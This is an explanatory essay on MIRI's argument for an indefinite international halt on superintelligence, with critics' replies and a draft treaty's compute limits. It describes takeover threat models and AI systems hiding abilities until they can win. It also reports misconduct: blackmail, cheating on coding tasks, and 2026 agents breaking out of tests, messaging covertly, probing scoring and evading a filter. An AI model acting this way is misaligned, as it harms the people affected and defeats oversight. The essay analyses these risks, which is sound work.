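# MIRI's case for an indefinite halt on superintelligence development, and what could end it

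## What is MIRI asking for, and how did it come to ask?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has asked the world's governments to agree to halt all work that advances toward artificial superintelligence until people understand such systems far better than they do now. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, is its president, and Malo Bourgon has been its chief executive since 2023.

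Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it slightly differently, as AI that surpasses humanity in every strategically important activity, such as economic, scientific and military work. No superintelligence exists yet by either definition, and MIRI says it does not know when one might. According to the briefing, MIRI would not be surprised if it took two years or five, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty. In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an earlier milestone at which AI roughly matches people across most mental work. Their median forecast was nine years and their mean was 14.6, with one researcher forecasting 52.

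Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, which is separate from the problem of making it capable. Suppose a company wants an AI system to write correct software and uses automatic tests to grade its attempts. A system that tends strongly to write correct software and one that tends strongly to pass tests will behave alike until a shortcut turns up that passes the tests without doing the work. MIRI regards giving a superintelligence the right goals as a large scientific challenge in its own right, and thinks the field is very unlikely to meet it before somebody builds a superintelligence.

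Such a gap can open because of how developers make these systems. A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with as many as trillions of adjustable numbers, which nobody sets by hand. To make a language model, developers start with random values and have the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across an enormous quantity of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out which small change to each number would have made the predictions slightly better, and applies it. Later the model attempts problems, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a success. In an interview with the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), Soares said that models trained this way learn tendencies rather than follow instructions, and that training on hundreds of millions of hard problems instils any behaviour that helps, including cheating and hoarding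 resources. MIRI describes this as growing AI rather than crafting it. Developers can read every number in the finished network, but MIRI maintains that they still cannot explain why it made a given choice. MIRI argues that a superintelligence made this way would very probably kill everyone, because it would compete with people for the same resources and win.

### From hurrying AI along to asking for a stop

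According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the institute to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an idealised reasoning agent would behave. In 2017 it began to concentrate on a new set of engineering-heavy research directions. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this last push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

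MIRI spent most of two decades trying to solve alignment, the alternative to the halt it now asks for. That experience gives its request some weight, but it is weaker evidence about how hard alignment is, since it reflects the failure of one small group with its own approach.

MIRI did not demand a halt right away. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post whose title announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls it ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but little beyond the title was a joke. Yudkowsky wrote in earnest that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, and that people should work to improve the odds anyway. He proposed measuring "dignity" by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, log₂(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the probability of surviving. On that scale, a project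 that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns about one bit, however tiny the chance was. The post also contained an early reason for the later demand, since it implied that restraint by a few careful companies could not be enough. Yudkowsky wrote that if Google's DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both backed off from a dangerous system, that would only mean that Facebook's laboratory destroyed the world perhaps a year later.

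The public demand came a year later. On 29 March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected those who had signed, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every advanced chip sold, shut down the large computing clusters, and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms became more efficient. He was willing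 to see a rogue data centre destroyed by airstrike. The only exception he could imagine was for narrow systems trained only on problems in biology, and he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters.

MIRI had not expected the article's reception. It was TIME's most visited page for a week, and MIRI thought many readers with no technical background reacted sensibly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December Bourgon took part in one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums, closed sessions at which senators heard from invited experts. By his account, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)",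 the probability they assigned to AI leading to a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that nobody at MIRI would have predicted this at the start of the year.

At the beginning of 2024 the institute made the change official, placing policy and communication ahead of research. Its policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which left less time for a technical solution, and the public had proved easier to talk to than MIRI expected. Bourgon wrote that efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked even less likely to succeed. The case for a halt therefore depends on how MIRI ranks these plans, and someone who rates one of the others higher can accept much of the case and still reject its conclusion.

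One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with part of it in a footnote to the same document. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term. She expected more from persuading decision-makers inside the AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years. No government had adopted a halt by the autumn of 2026.

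### The demand since 2024

After that, MIRI mostly spelled out the demand for different audiences. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) spoke of hitting the brakes on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, for "a very long time". The briefing added that oversight in one country and a few close allies would not be enough, because it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence that nobody can steer.

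In May 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a paper that compared four courses the world might take. MIRI's *Summary* of it, from April 2026, sets them out:

- *Off Switch and Halt*: countries jointly build the means to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use them.
- *US National Project*: the United States races to superintelligence in order to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
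- *Light-Touch*: governments leave the main decisions to the companies, which is roughly how things stood in April 2026.
- *Threat of Sabotage*: rival states keep one another's projects in check by threatening to wreck them.

MIRI arrives at a halt by rejecting three alternatives. It rejects a national race because that means building superintelligence before anyone knows how to steer it, and because rivals would have reason to attack. Light regulation would not address the risk of losing control. Mutual sabotage might hold capabilities down for a while, but it requires each side to spot a dangerous project in time, it could start a war, and countries might keep building powerful systems for economic reasons. MIRI's argument depends heavily on the premise that loss of control is the default outcome, which is the main reason for rejecting both the race and light regulation.

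Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to the general public with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the book has three parts: the case that AI is dangerous, a fictional story of how a disaster might unfold, and a discussion of what to do. It reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, MIRI (2025) reported in its December appeal for funds. That September, MIRI (2025) also published a blog post against a compromise that many people find attractive, a single international project under tight controls with all other development banned. MIRI argued that by far the most likely result would still be that everyone dies. It wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, including a careful monopoly.

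In November 2025 the institute published a draft international agreement with legal prohibitions and ways to verify compliance. On 26 November, Bourgon appeared before the Canadian parliament's ethics committee, which was studying how to regulate AI (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025). He told members that the draft was meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence "until we can create it safely", and that the political will for anything like it was certainly lacking (transcript on openparliament.ca).

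By the autumn of 2026 Soares was making the case more urgently in the general press. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay published by Zeteo on 15 September, called for immediate action on the warning signs. A week later Exame printed its interview, in which he proposed that the United States and China treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought a deal between those two countries would be enough to stop any company or third country from going ahead alone. He did not believe there were decades in which to negotiate, but he noted that treaties tend to come quickly in a crisis. In October he told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, why he no longer saves for retirement, as TechSpot reported in *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). He puts the chance that humanity has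 less than ten years left above 50%, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, written for Fortune. That estimate is his own judgement, with no calculation that others could check. He argued without a figure to Exame, saying that when a bus is heading for a cliff, one stops it before arguing about the exact chance that a tree will catch it.

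### What "indefinite" means

MIRI's proposed halt has no end date, but MIRI does not intend it to be permanent. In 2023, Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman intelligence safe could very reasonably take at least half as long as the more than sixty years between the first proposal of artificial intelligence and the systems of that time. That suggests three decades or more, but it is a guess at how hard the problem is, and the proposal does not let the halt lapse after thirty years.

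In MIRI's 2024 update, Bourgon wrote that the institute would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. The book's central claim is also conditional, and Soares told Exame that the first word of its title is "if". The claim covers only a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques.

### The off switch, the halt and the way out

Discussions of MIRI's position often run together three things that a person could accept or reject separately.

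The *off switch* is the technical, legal and institutional capability to stop frontier AI development if governments choose to. Building it starts with identifying the relevant developers, tracking the hardware, and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. It also requires plans and a chain of command so that a decision to restrict can take effect quickly. Bourgon conceded to the Canadian committee that the name is unfortunate, because having an off switch does not mean shutting down all AI development. MIRI promotes it as the best available step while there is no political will for a halt, and argues that it should appeal to people who worry about terrorism or instability but give little thought to extinction. The infrastructure could take years to build, so MIRI wants to start before anyone has agreed to use it. The briefing acknowledges that the off switch protects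 against superintelligence only if governments use it in time.

The *halt* is a decision to use that capability worldwide and keep using it. In MIRI's summary, a short pause, perhaps after an accident that governments recognise as a warning, would allow time to arrange a lasting moratorium on every dangerous activity. Narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, would probably continue. Supporting the halt takes a much stronger belief than supporting the off switch. In the discussion under the 2024 update, a reader worried that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research seemed to make progress. Someone replying from MIRI's side said they would be "much less gung-ho" about government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time.

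The *exit* is whatever would justify lifting the halt, plus the research needed to get there. The 2024 update names two conditions. Humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, must have changed drastically, and people must be able to secure the systems against malicious or incautious users. Later statements are looser. The April 2026 summary refers to a field advanced enough to build powerful systems safely. None of these statements includes a test that an official could apply, and Bourgon acknowledged that regulators may find it hard to tell when the threshold has been met.

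He mentioned Soares's proposed way around the difficulty, which was for researchers to give up on building AGI from scratch and instead pursue the enhancement of human intelligence or the emulation of human brains on computers, where the risks are far lower and success is easier to recognise. Soares and Yudkowsky go further and hold that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, but should leave it to smarter successors. Others at MIRI have more hope for today's researchers. A halt would not by itself settle any of this, and MIRI now works mostly on the halt. Its December 2025 appeal describes two teams working to stop the race, one for communications and one for governance.

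## Why does MIRI expect superintelligence built by present methods to kill everyone?

MIRI argues its case at two lengths: in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and in MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that Rob Bensinger and his colleagues wrote independently of it. The reasoning in both rests on five premises:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. Once machines match people across most mental work, they will soon far exceed them.
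2. A machine that can solve long, hard problems in the real world will behave as if it has goals, and will pursue them persistently.
3. Present training methods will give that machine goals its developers did not intend.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more control, so the machine will compete with people for both.
5. A superintelligence would win that competition, and people would not survive it.

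### The premises in detail

MIRI supports the first premise with the history of automation. Once computers could do a mental task, they have generally gone on to do it far better than any human. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, surpassed every human player after three days without seeing any human games. Machines also have hardware advantages. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. AI systems can also help improve AI systems, so that each gain speeds up the next, a loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence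 explosion". Most of the book's critics accept that machines could pass the human level, but dispute how suddenly it would happen.

In the second premise, a system has a goal if it persistently changes the world to bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or feelings. Stockfish, the top chess program, meets this definition. No opponent can persuade it to go easy, and when someone blocks its plan it finds another. MIRI claims that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal in this sense. A company that wants an AI system to run an engineering project for months needs one that anticipates obstacles, works around them and stays on task, and such a system may also work around limits that its makers meant it to respect. MIRI thinks early chatbots seemed to lack goals for the same reason that they were bad at long projects.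 If MIRI is right, systems that plan further ahead should also be more tenacious, which anyone can check on ordinary systems. MIRI notes that OpenAI's o1 model, which planned further ahead than its predecessors, also behaved more tenaciously.

Much of the book concerns the third premise. Developers could choose a goal that turns out badly when a very capable system carries it out, which researchers call the outer alignment problem. They could also fail to instil the goal they chose, which is the inner alignment problem. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental because training rewards outward behaviour that developers can score, and gives them no way to put a particular goal into the network or check that it is there.

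Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with evolution to explain what they expect to happen instead. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for how well they passed on their genes, but it did not make this their aim in life. They evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, a sex drive and a wish for status, which served reproduction in the conditions of the time but stopped serving it once people invented junk food and contraception. MIRI calls such appetites proxies, meaning stand-ins that track the target only while conditions stay familiar. It expects training to produce proxies in AI systems too, and expects them to stop tracking the target once a system is capable enough to change its own conditions.

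The book illustrates this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users engaged. According to a review by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the simplest version of a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and forces them to chat with delight all day. With one complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills the people and talks to those instead. With another, it spends eternity receiving strings of nonsense that trigger its response to engagement more strongly than any conversation could. Yudkowsky and Soares think reality would contain many such complications, so they don't expect anyone to predict the final goal.

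MIRI does not think developers' usual corrective, reinforcement learning from human feedback, helps much. This method trains a model to give the answers that human raters would score highly. MIRI compares it to training a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns that certain behaviour has certain consequences, but it does not come to care whether the keeper lives.

Under the fourth premise, it hardly matters which wrong goal a system ends up with. Suppose its only goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in the way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, the system has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal or shutting it down, because either would keep it from moving the ball. Power and materials help with nearly every goal, including this one.

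MIRI concludes from this that people might die in three ways. The system might use the air, water and sunlight they need, and even their bodies, as matter and energy for its goal. It might kill them because they could build a rival superintelligence with different aims. Or it might ignore them while its machinery multiplied, until waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable, perhaps within months. MIRI rejects some optimists' appeal to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI argues that the law breaks down when the stronger party has more to gain from overpowering the weaker, just as people did not go on trading with horses once they had cars.

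To explain why it thinks a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, MIRI asks readers to picture, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than normal people. Each of them would do about two hundred years of work a week. MIRI concedes that waiting for experiments would slow them down. But it argues that they could reduce the number of tests through careful planning and simulations, as designers of space probes do. They would also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can build things and run experiments much faster than human-scale equipment. The system could hide its abilities until it was ready and prepare several attempts at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

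### The first critical try

These premises explain why a mistake would be fatal, but they do not explain why developers could not find the mistake beforehand, as engineers have done with cars and aircraft. MIRI's explanation is that alignment has to work on the *first critical try*, the first time an AI could really take over, after which nobody can correct an error. The reasoning goes step by step:

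1. Developers train a system that is too weak to take over. When it misbehaves they notice, adjust the training and try again. They survive every failure at this stage.
2. After many rounds the system behaves well. Developers would see this if it had acquired the goals they intended. They would also see it if the system had acquired other goals and good behaviour happened to serve them for the time being.
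3. Developers make the system more capable, until it could defeat any attempt to stop it. It now has an option that no safe test could have offered, because a test is safe only if takeover is impossible.
4. If the system has the intended goals, people are fine. If it has others, it can act on them, and it will resist anyone who tries to change them.

Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why more good behaviour at the second step may not help:

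P(right goals | good behaviour) / P(wrong goals | good behaviour) = [P(right goals) / P(wrong goals)] × [P(good behaviour | right goals) / P(good behaviour | wrong goals)]

The last bracket measures how strong the evidence is. If a weak system with the wrong goals would behave just as well as one with the right goals, the bracket equals one, and no amount of good behavior changes the odds. If most wrong goals would lead to visibly bad behavior early on, the bracket is large and testing is informative. Much of the dispute between MIRI and its critics is about the size of this number.

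MIRI thinks an AI's good behavior in tests does not show how it would behave once it could take power. Giving a candidate power in a board game doesn't show whether he would abuse real power if he knows he is being watched, because even people of modest intelligence can behave well until the opportunity comes. An AI could also behave differently after gaining power without having deceived anyone. Our ancestors weren't hiding a weakness for junk food, since junk food didn't exist yet. Scott Alexander makes the same point about Mink, a hypothetical chatbot, which might sincerely report that it wants good conversations with people, just as someone who had never heard of opioids would deny wanting any.

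A theory that predicted a system's behaviour with real power from its behaviour in training would avoid the problem, because engineers could calculate what they cannot safely try. MIRI accepts that such a theory is possible in principle but thinks nobody is close to one. It adds that people could fully test the theory only once, by letting a much smarter system see a genuine chance to take over and watching what it does. In the book, as Kraus recounts, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch. Experts disagree about whether anyone could recognise a correct theory before that test.

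### Two probabilities

MIRI's leaders have published two estimates of the chance of extinction. The essay gives the research leadership's estimate, which is "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response from governments in the near term, and sets no deadline. Soares's estimate, also reported in Mint's *‘I don't save for retirement now’*, is more than 50% within ten years and is not conditional on what governments do. He does not regard extinction as inevitable, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026).

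The ten-year figure is roughly the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence within the decade multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if they do. If the chance of death is 90%, the chance of building it must be above about 56% for the product to exceed one half. A person could therefore agree with Soares about what a superintelligence would do and still find his ten-year figure too high, because they expect the technology later or expect governments to stop it. The book's central claim concerns only the chance of death, and Soares words it more cautiously than the title does. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that everybody dying would be "the most likely outcome".

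The estimates are personal judgements, and other people who take the danger seriously give lower ones. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* cites Hinton at around 10% for the next decade and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, at more than 10%. Hinton's estimates have varied, and MIRI quotes him saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Alexander's estimate is below 25%. Yudkowsky, by contrast, once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, a claim Kraus calls premature.

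The structure of the argument gives some reason for caution about the highest of these estimates. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To reach 90% overall, the premises must average about 98% each. Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy, because people who use it tend to treat each step as independent when the truth of the early steps makes the later ones more likely. He has a point, since a machine that far exceeds people in every mental skill is more likely to win a conflict with them. But the premises must average 98% even after allowing for this, and the evidence for the third premise in particular is not that strong. The same arithmetic also gives little reason for optimism. Alexander thinks it reasonable to object that the case chains many assumptions together, but finds it hard to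 choose probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade.

### Would training really produce such alien goals?

In his review for the legal publication Lawfare, Kraus argues that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. He doubts that evolution is a good guide to the difficulty of alignment, because no engineer was there to pause natural selection, run tests and make changes, and no company had to turn its results into a useful, legal product.

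Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) press the same objection harder in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, because they wrote the essay for Mechanize, an AI company whose work, by their account, critics say will destroy the world. They argue that evolution controls motives only coarsely, because it can act only on the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think learning within a human lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is, and that there you do get what you train for. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody regards lending at interest as immoral, for example, will very probably think so too.

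In an essay written before this criticism, MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both processes find minimally workable solutions first and then build on them, which is how proxies arise. This partly answers the objection by giving a reason to expect some mismatch between the training target and the resulting goal. But it does not establish how large the mismatch would be, and the premise requires one large enough to kill people. The critics' example also has a weakness, because a child learns its culture's view of lending with a brain that evolution has already adapted to living with other people, and nobody has shown that training on human text gives a network an equivalent starting point.

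Kraus is also wary of the book's comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, three fields in which engineers have little room for error. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in their online supplement that some comparisons make alignment look easier. They respond that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligence, do not copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink humanity. Kraus calls this another analogy, and replies that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed from comparatively harmless chat assistants. He wrote that in December 2025, and events the next summer made chat assistants look less harmless. He thinks the best reason for optimism is the prospect of using AI to speed up alignment research, an approach MIRI rejects.

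### Is there a sharp line between before and after?

The argument about the first critical try sounds most convincing if one AI system leaps from harmless to unstoppable. The book's story about an AI called Sable contains such a leap. The fictional company that owns Sable has a new technique that lets the AI grow much smarter by running on more chips at once, and the trouble begins during a single test. Alexander objects that this extra, unjustified assumption replaces the future that he and other moderates expect, in which many competing systems improve over several years. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares should spend more time justifying the technique if they think it is likely, and that otherwise he sees no reason to include it. He has argued with them about sudden jumps before and still does not understand why they expect one.

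Barnett and his colleagues object more generally that AI systems will pass through a wide range between being powerless and being able to take over the world easily, and that people will be able to observe and correct problems on the way. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle of this range, since nobody could simply switch the company off, but it could not conquer the world. They point out that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them.

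Yudkowsky and Soares present Sable only as an example, and their answer to the wider objection does not depend on speed. In the online supplement they imagine people trying to enslave a brood of unfriendly dragons. Whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly makes little difference, because once grown they will act together and roast their owners. Barnett and his colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether the speed at which they mature would matter. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* made MIRI's point without the analogy: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Even if AI improves gradually, developers must at some point rely on methods they have tried only on systems that could not win.

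That seems right, but it does not tell us how likely the methods are to fail. A sceptic in the same discussion accepted that the safe and dangerous conditions differ but argued that they might still be alike in the ways that matter, as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post defending the book against a hostile review, another critic found MIRI's case "maybe plausible" without a radical discontinuity but saw no argument that made it certain. Gradual progress gives developers better tests, because a system with some power has a real chance to misuse it. Those tests would expose a system that grabs whatever it can get but miss one that waits until it is sure of winning, and a more capable system is more likely to see the advantage in waiting. So gradual progress weakens MIRI's case but does not remove the danger. Alexander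 himself helped with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes wrong gradually during testing and companies hand it control of the economy anyway, because it makes economic sense.

### Would a misaligned system win, and would everyone die?

Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. People could strengthen each obstacle that Sable overcomes in the story. AI companies could protect their models better against theft, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap, fast language models could check everything a more capable system writes for signs of malice. It is also unclear how quickly even a very intelligent system could invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories, particularly if it were only moderately smarter than people. By then there might be billions of other capable AI agents with an interest in stopping any one of them from taking over.

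Yudkowsky and Soares answer the last two points. They argue that a superintelligence would get more out of existing data, simulate what it could, design for a wide margin of error and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also argue that if people cannot steer one AI system, they cannot steer the others, and that the systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus replies that alignment might be easier than this assumes, and good enough to prevent widespread collusion without being perfect. Who would win therefore depends on the third premise, since the best defence against a hostile AI may be many friendly ones.

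The last step, from takeover to extinction, has less support even among people who worry about AI. In *More Was Possible*, a hostile review in Asterisk, Clara Collier writes that AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence could dominate the world and would be inclined to, but that it is more controversial whether people would then die out. MIRI's reply is the account of air, rivals and waste heat, which is plausible for a system that does not care about people at all. A system that cared about them slightly, perhaps as a side effect of learning from so much human writing, could have reason to spare them, since doing so would take few of its resources. This disagreement matters more for the book's title than for the case for a halt, because few people would want to build something that would take permanent control of the world, even if it left them alive.

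Kraus's question about what happens before superintelligence also matters for whether it would win. In the Sable story, the developers do no serious safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when a plague spreads for years. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic because lost jobs, deepfake scams and other disruptions would probably alarm people first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says that assessing such a sweeping statement would take a whole book.

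### Can any evidence count against the argument?

Barnett and his colleagues' most serious charge is that a theory about how training works is effectively unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences, because nobody can test it on existing systems. They do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they do want the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

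Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing systems in their online supplement. Among other examples, they cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to let a person die in an artificial scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect this if training gives AI systems alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. Barnett and his colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human failings, and that they are rare.

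Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI system's friendliness as weak evidence about its real goals, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his colleagues answer that one could say the same of anybody. They point out that a coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is unfair to MIRI in one respect, because people know a great deal about what other people are like and lack that background knowledge about a neural network. It is also reasonable to give bad behaviour more weight than good. Developers train hard against bad behaviour, so when it survives, it is evidence of how well the training works. It is much weaker evidence of the system's underlying goals, which are what the two sides disagree about.

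MIRI does not seem to have replied to the essay itself. Some defenders of the pessimistic view answer that the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides. They say pessimists made predictions that could have proved wrong when they disagreed with people who thought AI would remain a passive tool. Pessimists and the optimists who also expect capable, goal-directed AI disagree mainly about the final outcome, so the optimists' view is no easier to test in advance. This is a fair reply to the charge, but it also means that successful predictions about AI agents do little to justify 90% confidence in extinction.

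### The agent incidents of 2026

Incidents in 2026 gave both sides new evidence. In July, OpenAI agents being evaluated for hacking ability broke into another company's live systems. The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but they had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in cases going back to April. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

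These incidents support the second premise fairly well. Nobody asked the agents to leave their assigned targets, and they treated a boundary as something to get around to complete a task, as MIRI would expect. The messages between them also somewhat support MIRI's warning that AI systems might cooperate with one another without regard for what people want. The incidents are evidence against the assumption that developers can reliably keep a capable system inside a test environment.

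They say much less about the third premise. An agent that tries to work out how its test is scored is pursuing something very close to what its training rewarded. MIRI can call that a proxy, since the score stands in for doing the task properly. Barnett and his colleagues can call it reward hacking, or exploiting a scoring system, which they already count as a plausible risk because existing systems have done it. METR's account does not suggest that the agents wanted power for its own sake. Most of the agents were also in tests that asked them to hack something, so the developers wanted them to break into computers, but the agents chose the wrong targets.

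These incidents test the alternative of finding and fixing faults as they appear, but they don't test the first critical try, because all of these systems were too weak to take over and people were able to stop them. OpenAI paused some training in August and tightened its controls, yet the network filter failed in September. The company then paused more work and shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Stopping work at this cost is a better response to a shock than Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about humanity would suggest, although the company's first fixes did not hold.

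MIRI's essay had warned that people might misread such a period. The first systems to behave dangerously will do so incompetently, leading some observers to conclude too soon that the behaviour is harmless. Training against the visible signs may then teach later systems to hide them. If incidents become rarer after more rounds of fixes, the agents may have been corrected or may have become harder to catch, and developers will not be able to tell which from the number of incidents alone.

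## What would the halt forbid, and how long could it hold?

In November 2025, MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of a fifteen-article draft agreement for the halt and the reasons for each article. The United States and China would sign first and then bring in other countries.

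The agreement addresses two ways developers can make AI systems more capable. They can use more computation in training, or they can find better algorithms that achieve more with the same computation. If governments restricted only the first, progress would continue through the second. The agreement therefore limits the size of training runs, controls the chips so that governments can enforce those limits, and restricts research.

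### What the agreement bans and what it allows

The limits on training count floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform:

- Above the *Strict Threshold* of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train an AI system.
- Between the *Monitored Threshold* of 10²² FLOP and the Strict Threshold, a developer must report the run in advance and open its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on the agency's whitelist.
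- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a system without permission.

The ban would limit training computation to less than leading companies already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because they wanted a margin for better algorithms. They would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for setting limits below current levels.

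A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers post-training, which is training done after a model's main training run. The agreement also counts any new training of models that existed before the agreement took effect as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not recall those models, but they could try to stop people from changing them substantially.

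The agreement relies on monitoring chips to catch illegal training runs. It defines a *covered chip cluster* as any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which are AI chips designed by Nvidia. Owners would have to move these clusters to declared and monitored sites, though large data centres could stay where they are and admit inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. On fairly optimistic assumptions, they need a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an unmonitored owner could easily reach the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the upper one.

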